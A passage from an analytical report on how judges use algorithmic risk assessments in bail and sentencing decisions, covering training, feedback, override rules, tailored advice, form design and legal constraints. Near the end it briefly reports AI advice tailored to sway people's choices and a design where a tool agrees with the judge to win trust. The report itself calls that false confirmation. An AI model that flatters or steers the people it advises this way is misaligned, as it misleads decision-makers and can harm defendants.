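| Correct decisions in total | 46 | 52 | 64 |

The course that improves judgement adds three times as many correct decisions as the course that raises use, but a researcher who counted only overrides would conclude that it had no effect. With a weaker tool that is right in 40 of the disagreements, the course that raises use reduces correct decisions from 54 to 48.

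The Pakistani trial measured how judges used the assistant far better than it measured how well they judged its answers. The shift away from open legal questions is a sign that judges learned which tasks suit the assistant. To find out whether they also learned to spot a bad answer, the researchers would have needed to give trained and untrained judges the same flawed answers and count how many each group accepted. Courts could run a similar test with risk scores. The fault in the Allegheny County hotline tool created such a test by accident, but it compared senior and junior screeners, not trained and untrained ones.

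### Feedback on past decisions

Another way to improve judgement is to tell judges how their past decisions turned out, which bail judges rarely learn systematically. Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, who also worked on the study of 62 bail judges, designed an experiment to provide this feedback in *Providing Feedback to Judges in Texas and New York* (2022). They planned to randomly assign about 180 judges to receive private feedback or carry on as before. The feedback would show each judge's release rate and "good conduct" rate, the share of released defendants who came to court and were not arrested again in the three months after the bail hearing. Dobbie and Yang would update it regularly, for example every six months, and compare the groups over two years or more.

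A related Texas experiment, *Reducing Racial Disparities in Bail Decisions*, combined private feedback with public reports on each judge. According to the William T. Grant Foundation, it would involve about 50 judges who hear felony cases in four counties. Judges in the treatment group would get an email every one or two months, and researchers would record whether the judges opened the material. Another design in the AEA RCT Registry added a benchcard, a form for use during hearings, and asked judges to list any other factors important in the case.

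None of these designs tests feedback on how judges use an algorithm, though they could easily have been extended to do so. The researchers planned to finish the Texas and New York experiment in 2025, but no results seem to have appeared, and Yang's list of papers includes none. Evidence that feedback improves bail decisions is therefore still missing.

One weakness of this kind of feedback is that judges can raise their good conduct rate simply by becoming stricter. Any evaluation would have to deal with this, and reporting the release rate as well helps.

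The misconduct rates in a six-month report are also noisy. The 62 bail judges averaged about 90 cases in the data every six months and released a little over 70 of those defendants. If the true misconduct rate among a judge's released defendants were 15%, chance alone could produce a reported rate from about 7% to 23%. A judge might learn the wrong lesson from a bad half-year, much as the less skilled judges became stricter after a single serious crime.

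Feedback on overrides would better help a judge decide how much to trust a tool. A report could list the defendants whom the judge released against the tool's advice and show what share of them committed misconduct. It could not do the same for defendants whom the judge detained against the tool's advice, because no one can observe what they would have done if released. The feedback would therefore mostly show misconduct that followed lenient decisions, and might push judges toward detention even if their lenient overrides were good.

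### How large a test would need to be

A trial of training or feedback would have too few judges, like the comparison by experience. If a court trained a random half of the 62 bail judges, it could reliably detect only an improvement in skill of about 2.3 percentage points or more, which is far more than we should expect from a short course.

A trial would need roughly 320 judges to detect an improvement of 1 point. Comparing each judge with their own earlier record would reduce the number somewhat, because skill is fairly stable over time. Few American courts have that many bail judges, so several would have to pool their results, although their tools and bail laws may differ. Pakistan's experiment enrolled almost five times as many judges through a single national academy, and a country that used one risk assessment in all its courts could do the same.

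## Designing advice for judges who differ

Besides training its judges, a court can adapt the advice, or the rules for departing from it, to the judges it has. There are four main ways to do this.

| Design | What differs between judges | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Same advice for all, with written reasons for overrides | Nothing | A good override takes as much effort as a bad one |
| Freedom to override based on a judge's record | Who may override | Records are too noisy to identify skilled judges reliably |
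| Advice adapted to how a judge responds | The advice | Defendants with the same facts get different advice |
| Changed presentation | Nothing | Extra information helps only judges who use it well |

An invented court shows how much these designs could gain. It has 100 bail judges. When 10 of them override the tool, they cut misconduct by 2 percentage points compared with following the tool's ranking at the same release rate. When the other 90 override it, they raise misconduct by 3 points. If every judge may override freely, the average effect is:

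(10 × −2 + 90 × 3) / 100 = +2.5 points

This is close to the average shortfall of 2.4 points among the 62 mid-Atlantic bail judges. The effect would be 0 if nobody overrode the tool and −0.2 if only the 10 skilled judges did. Nearly all of the possible gain therefore comes from preventing bad overrides rather than protecting good ones.

### Written reasons

The simplest design gives every judge the same advice and requires an explanation for departing from it. In New Jersey, a judge who sets release terms contrary to a risk assessment's recommendation must explain why in the release order (New Jersey Revised Statutes, 2021).

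Requiring judges to write a reason for each override might make them think again, or it might only make overriding more of a nuisance. If the nuisance stopped a third of all overrides in the invented court, regardless of their quality, the average harm would fall from 2.5 points to about 1.7, but the skilled judges would also lose a third of their good overrides. A rule that mostly stopped careless overrides would do better, but nobody seems to have measured whether requiring a reason does this.

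Kentucky required judges to give a brief reason for overriding a recommendation, but the median judge still overrode about two-thirds of the time. Because the state introduced the recommendations and this requirement together, the effect of the requirement alone is unknown.

Judges' reasons for overrides may be more useful as data. The 62 bail judges made 3,142 lenient overrides, too few per judge to say much about individuals. If judges had picked one of ten standard reasons for each override, each reason would have had an average of about 314 cases. At a misconduct rate of 20%, the standard error for each reason would be about 2.3 percentage points. A court could learn, for example, whether defendants released because of family support behave better than their scores predict. The records could not test harsh overrides in the same way.

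The design also assumes that the recommendation deserves to be the default. In New Jersey, the recommendation is partly a policy choice. *Directive #08-22*, an instruction to the state's courts, explains that a change in the law requires pretrial staff to recommend against release for certain gun charges. Judges who release one of these defendants may have to justify departing from the risk assessment even if they agree with its estimate of the risk.

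New Jersey's Supreme Court has limited how far judges can rely on algorithmic advice. In a 2018 ruling published by New Jersey Courts, it revised its rule on recommendations against release and let some detained defendants ask for a new hearing. Defendants qualified if the judge had relied solely on a recommendation based only on the type of charge, and the charge was not one of those the statute singles out. Judges in New Jersey may therefore need reasons for following the advice as well as for rejecting it. This seems sensible, because requiring reasons only for rejection could encourage judges to agree with the advice.

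### Freedom to override based on a judge's record

A court would not need to restrict anyone if its weaker judges followed the tool and its stronger judges relied on themselves. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), a study of people and AI managing stock, describes how this sorting can benefit the group. Suppose a tool is right 70% of the time, a weak judge 60% and a strong judge 80%. If the weak judge copies the tool and the strong one ignores it, they average 75%, compared with 70% for the tool alone or for the two judges unaided. Neither judge does better than the more accurate of the tool and their own judgement.

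Skilled and unskilled mid-Atlantic judges overrode the tool about equally often. A court that wanted the benefit would therefore have to use each judge's record to decide who may override the tool.

In the invented court, let s be the share of skilled judges among those allowed to override. Their overrides reduce misconduct only if:

−2s + 3(1 − s) < 0, so s > 0.6

More than 60% of the judges who pass the screen must be skilled. Suppose the court's screen passes 6 of the 10 skilled judges and 9 of the 90 unskilled ones.

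| Who may override | Skilled | Unskilled | Average effect of their overrides | Effect across all 100 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10 | 90 | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| Judges who pass the screen | 6 | 9 | +1.0 | +0.15 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | n/a | 0 |
| Skilled judges only | 10 | 0 | −2.0 | −0.2 |

This screen passes most of the skilled judges and stops nine-tenths of the unskilled ones, but only 40% of those who pass are skilled, because unskilled judges are far more common. The screen removes 94% of the harm caused by full discretion, while a ban on overrides would remove all of it. To do better than a ban while passing 6 skilled judges, the screen would have to pass fewer than 4 of the 90 unskilled ones.

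For the actual bail judges, the required share of skilled judges is even higher. Those labelled high-skill cut misconduct by 1.5 points and the others raised it by 3.5, so at least 70% of the judges allowed to override would have to be high-skill for overrides not to raise misconduct overall.

Most background traits would not help a real court screen judges, since only a police career predicted skill among the 62 judges. Past performance is a better guide. Among the 54 judges with at least 100 cases in both the earlier and the later period, Angelova and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between past and later performance, after allowing for statistical noise.

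That is a strong link by the standards of this field, but a rough calculation suggests it is not strong enough. Suppose skill follows a bell curve, with an average gap of 2.4 points and 90% of judges doing worse than the tool. The standard deviation would be about 1.9 points. The top tenth of a bell curve lies on average 1.75 standard deviations from the middle, so the tenth of judges with the best records would later have an average gap of:

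2.4 − 1.75 × 0.64 × 1.9 ≈ +0.3 points

Even these judges would do slightly worse than the tool. Only about the best 5%, or 3 of the 62, could be expected to match it. The inputs are uncertain enough that these judges could in fact do better than the tool, but a court would be unwise to count on that.

A longer record would help, but at a misconduct rate of 15%, a judge has to release about 1,275 defendants before the standard error of that rate falls to 1 percentage point. The study's data include roughly 150 releases a year per judge, so this would take eight or nine years, during which the judge, the tool and the law might all change.

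Judges could also game the screen. Comparing them with the tool at the same release rate stops them from improving their record by being strict. But a judge who copied the tool throughout the evaluation would have a gap of zero, better than 90% of colleagues, and could earn the right to override it without having shown any skill at doing so. To prevent this, the screen would have to require judges to beat the tool, which fewer could do.

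Restricting judges also removes evidence about their decisions. A judge who may not override the tool can't show that their judgment has improved. If nearly every judge follows the tool, researchers lose the variation between lenient and strict judges that let them estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. A court could keep this evidence by letting every judge decide freely in a random tenth of cases.

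Angelova and colleagues estimate that following the tool's ranking at current release rates would prevent only about 300 cases of misconduct a year and save society about $2.8 million. Releasing everyone would free about 1,950 more people a year, worth about $58 million in earnings and government benefits, though total misconduct would rise somewhat. If those estimates are roughly right, how strict the court is matters much more than which judges may override the tool.

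### Advice adapted to how a judge responds

A court could design advice around how judges use it instead of restricting the judges. Most tools recommend the decision that would be best if the tool decided alone. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, argue that a tool should instead give the recommendation that leads the person to the best decision.

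In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the tool can recommend either of two decisions or stay silent. The person either complies with a recommendation or ignores it, and McLaughlin and Spiess assume that nobody does the opposite of the advice out of spite. The outcome of a case then depends on the recommendation if the person complies, and on the person's own decision otherwise. A recommendation that would be wrong as a decision can still be right as advice, because the person will ignore it where it is wrong.

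In an invented bail example, a tool gives 100 defendants the same score. Sixty have a relative in court who will house them, which the judge knows but the tool's data don't include. If released, 6 of these 60 would commit misconduct, as would 24 of the other 40. If a bad release and a needless detention are equally serious, a tool deciding alone would release all 100, because only 30 would commit misconduct.

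Judge E always releases defendants who have a relative in court and otherwise follows the advice. Judge F always follows the advice.

| Errors per 100 defendants | Judge E | Judge F |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends release | 30 | 30 |
| Tool recommends detention | 22 | 70 |

For Judge E, the better advice is to detain, because it affects only the 40 risky defendants. Judge E then makes 6 bad releases and 16 needless detentions. The same advice leads Judge F to detain 70 people needlessly. If the court has to give both judges the same advice, it should recommend release, even though this gives up the improvement in Judge E's decisions.

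McLaughlin and Spiess tested the idea in an online hiring game with 1,083 people, none of them judges. Each participant decided whether to hire each of 25 imaginary applicants. Participants knew which job each applicant had applied for, and the algorithm had data on the applicants' personality types. Applicants for engineering jobs were always good, so participants needed no help with them, while 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants were good.

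| Advice | Correct decisions | Decisions against the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | n/a |
| Best decision for the algorithm alone | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Best decision for sales and communications applicants only | 81.6% | 25.6% |

The advice in the last row ignored engineers on the assumption that people would hire them anyway. It led to more overrides and better decisions, so a manager who preferred the tool with fewer overrides would have chosen the worse one.

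McLaughlin and Spiess also tested versions that sometimes gave no advice. The most sophisticated of these should have been best for a perfectly rational user, but it scored 80.1%, no better than the simpler design. Its complexity seems to have hurt performance. Of the 961 participants who received advice, 376 got at least one question about their algorithm wrong, and the benefits appeared mainly among those who understood it.

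A court would rarely know in advance how its judges will respond. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore propose a cautious rule that needs only past decisions made without a tool. It finds the kinds of case where people often made mistakes and recommends the opposite decision there. If both kinds of error are equally costly, the tool should recommend against a decision when the share of such decisions that were mistakes is at least:

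1 / (1 + κ)

Here κ (kappa) is the probability that people accept advice when they would otherwise be wrong, divided by the probability that they accept it when they would otherwise be right. If κ is 1, people accept good and bad corrections equally often, and the tool should give advice when at least half of the decisions were mistakes. If κ is 2, the threshold falls to a third. If κ is 0.5, it rises to two-thirds, because people accept bad corrections more often than good ones.

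The rule uses the same κ for every judge. To fit the advice to individual judges, a court would have to estimate a κ for each. That requires each judge's unaided decisions and the outcomes for detained defendants, and courts have neither. The more a court tailored its advice, the more it would depend on estimates as noisy as those used for screening.

Other experiments have adapted advice to the person, with mixed lessons for courts. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that some people relied too much on AI throughout the study, but personality tests barely predicted which people would do so. To identify such judges, a court would have to observe how they respond to advice rather than give them a questionnaire.

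*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) adapted an AI assistant's explanations to the user's trust, which changed from one problem to the next. Doctors in the experiments accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. The assistant therefore gave people with low trust arguments for its answer and people with high trust arguments against it. This cut inappropriate reliance by up to 38%.

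The method would be hard to use in court. Participants learned the right answer after every problem, which bail judges do not. They also reported their trust each time, and the researchers could not reliably infer it from behaviour alone. Each group of doctors had only 20 members.

The strongest field evidence comes from an experiment with sales staff at a multinational pharmaceutical company, reported by Krakowski, Haftor and colleagues (2026) in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. They classed the staff by thinking style as adaptors, who generally prefer to improve established methods, or innovators, who prefer to do things differently. One group used an AI tool with working procedures, decision-making authority, training and incentives fitted to their thinking style. Another used the tool without this tailoring, and a control group worked as usual.

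Staff with a tailored AI arrangement booked 40% more meetings and sold 16% more, according to the Stockholm School of Economics' *AI that fits your personality boosts sales meetings by 40 percent*. With an untailored one, meetings and sales each fell by 20%. Interviews and other qualitative evidence suggested that the untailored arrangement left staff confused about their roles. A tool that helps some users can therefore do worse than no tool if the organisation ignores how people work.

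However, the experiment changed four things at once in the work around the AI, so it can't show which of them mattered. A court could fit training and procedures to a judge's style without much controversy, but it could hardly give judges different powers or pay according to personality. Courts also lack a measure of success as clear as sales.

Tailoring advice to people can also steer them. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) had 240 people rank three comparably good stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. When the AI framed the same recommendation and evidence around a participant's background and values, the proportion who changed their ranking rose from 35.0% to 59.2%. Participants noticed the tailoring and felt more influenced, but did not rate the AI as more trustworthy or more correct. Many bail cases also have more than one defensible answer, and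 a survey of judges' trust would miss this kind of influence.

*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) argues that advice designed to make up for a person's weaknesses is often worse where the person is strong, so the person sees it make mistakes and may ignore it when it is needed. It proposes switching between a model that matches the person's judgement, to build trust, and one that makes up for its weaknesses. In court, a tool that agreed with the judge to win trust would give the judge false confirmation, which could harm the defendant.

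### Changing what the judge sees

A court can avoid treating judges differently by changing the page they all read, for example by showing the predicted risk without a recommendation. The closest test of this change is Albright's study of Kentucky, where adding recommendations to existing risk ratings made judges more lenient. Removing the recommendations would probably undo much of that effect.

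A prediction without a recommendation leaves each judge to decide how much risk justifies detention. Whether that is a benefit depends on whether the court wants a common policy. In the mid-Atlantic study, judges' release rates ranged from just over 70% to more than 95% even with a common recommendation, and they would probably vary more without one.

It may be better to show the prediction and the policy separately. A New Jersey judge could see the estimated risk of a new arrest on one line and the legal requirement to recommend against release for this charge on the next. If the judge disagreed, both the judge and any reviewing court would know whether the disagreement was with the prediction or the policy. Courts should be careful not to remove too much information, though. Pennsylvania's commission hid the risk score and left only a vague suggestion, and almost no judge used it.

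Designers could also tell judges which inputs the tool uses. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an editors' overview in *Management Science*, describes three experiments by Maya Balakrishnan and colleagues on predicting demand for products. Participants tended to give the algorithm's advice the same weight in every case, whether or not they had useful information that the algorithm lacked. They therefore followed the advice too closely when they had such information and not closely enough when they didn't. Telling them which inputs the algorithm used reduced the problem.

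Suppose a tool estimates a 30% risk for each of two defendants, and the judge estimates 60% for both. The first has threatened a witness, and the second seemed sullen. A judge who always gives the tool half the weight settles on 45% for both, which is probably too low for the first and too high for the second. If the form showed that the tool counts missed court dates but not threats, the judge could see that the threat is new information.

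But the tool also ignores sullenness, so a judge could not learn from a list of its inputs that a defendant's manner is a poor guide. In the bail study, low-skill judges were much less likely than high-skill judges to release defendants who had no telephone number, though lacking one barely predicts misconduct.

A useful form would therefore have three short lists: facts already in the score, which judges might otherwise count twice; facts outside it that predict misconduct; and facts outside it that don't. Standard reasons for overrides, collected across the court, could help fill the second and third lists.

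A list can still mislead judges. If a form named mental illness as important because high-skill judges gave it weight, without saying why, other judges might detain people for being ill. The form would have to say what the illness is relevant to, such as whether the defendant can afford bail or needs help getting to court.

The court could also add useful facts to the tool's inputs, as Angelova and colleagues suggest. Better statistics alone would achieve little, since a machine-learning model that used the same inputs as the existing tool lowered misconduct by only 0.4 points on average. New facts might do more, and would help every judge who follows the score, even those who don't know how to interpret the facts themselves. They would also shrink the advantage of skilled judges, who would have less private information.

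Nobody appears to have tested these forms on judges. A court could do so cheaply by using the new form in a random half of cases and comparing decisions between the two halves, although judges might carry what they learned from one form to the other.

### Equal treatment and judicial independence

If a rule gives judges different powers or advice, a defendant's treatment depends on who is on duty. Suppose a man with a high risk score has a supportive family and a place in a treatment programme. A judge allowed to override the algorithm could release him, but a judge without that power would have to detain him, even if both believed he was safe to release.

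A defendant's outcome already depends partly on the chance of which magistrate hears the case, as the disagreements between Harris County's magistrates show. If a court let only its most accurate judges override the tool, most decisions would become more alike, since the other judges would follow it. But the court would then be deliberately treating defendants differently depending on their judge, which now happens unintentionally. A defendant could reasonably ask why the court had assigned a judge who could not override the tool, whatever the defendant said.

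One solution is to let any judge refer a case to a judge who may override the advice. Every defendant would then have the same route to an exception. The mid-Atlantic judges made nearly 7,000 overrides in about three and a half years, or between five and six a day, which a small group could probably review. The reviewing judge would have no direct impression of the defendant, but evidence on how well people detect lies suggests that this may matter little. Delay would be a bigger problem, since the defendant might spend the extra hours in jail.

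Judges' overrides can affect racial gaps as well as accuracy. About a third of the bail judges had smaller racial gaps in release among defendants of equal risk than the tool would have produced. Only 10% were more accurate than the tool. A screen based on accuracy alone would therefore take discretion away from at least a fifth of the judges, even though their overrides reduced racial gaps. A court that screened judges would have to decide which measure to use.

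Virginia law requires the judicial officer to make all decisions on pretrial release and sentencing, and no decision may go ahead without a human decision-maker. The Code of Virginia's *Artificial Intelligence-Based Tools* (2025), in force since 1 July 2025, covers any machine-based system that analyses data and generates recommendations or predictions, a definition broad enough to include risk scores as well as chatbots. The section was still in the online Code in June 2026, and Virginia Courts quote it in their rules on generative AI.

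The law does not require judges to give reasons when they depart from the advice, and it does not mention judges' records. A rule that forced most judges to adopt the tool's recommendation would be hard to reconcile with the law, because those judges would be making the decision in name only. Written reasons and clearer forms do not raise this problem.

Virginia also allows legal challenges to the use of any recommendation, which would be awkward for advice adapted to the judge. In the invented example, the tool recommends detention for a defendant with a 30% risk because it predicts that Judge E will ignore the advice where it is wrong. To challenge this, a defence lawyer would need to see the tool's model of Judge E, and Judge E would learn that the tool had been adjusting its advice to influence the decision. Judge E might then respond differently from the model's prediction.

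Judges' independence also depends on who controls the records of their performance. If court administrators can take away a judge's discretion based on statistics, judges may fear that the same power will be used against unpopular rulings. In states that elect judges, an opponent could use a judge's ranking in an advertisement, where a single bad release would probably attract more attention than the statistics. Keeping records private and using them only for feedback would avoid some of these problems, but would leave the least skilled judges free to decide as before.

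### When the aim is more than prediction

The case for restricting overrides depends on agreement about what a good decision is. The mid-Atlantic bail judges had a single legal aim, but sentencing judges have several, and no risk score captures them all.

A screen based on reoffending would treat Virginia judges' leniency toward young offenders as a lack of skill, and might take discretion away from the judges who gave the most weight to youth. McLaughlin and Spiess's rule has the same weakness. If it learned from past sentences and treated every new crime by a released offender as a mistake, it would recommend longer sentences for young offenders wherever judges had been lenient.

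At sentencing, safer designs do not interfere with the judge's aims. A form could give the risk of reoffending on one line and leave space on another for reasons unrelated to risk. If judges ticked a standard box for "youth" or "hardship", the sentencing commission could separate overrides based on mercy from those based on a different prediction, and check only the predictions against what happened. Judges could misuse the boxes to keep a poor prediction from being reviewed, so the commission would also need to read a sample of the files.
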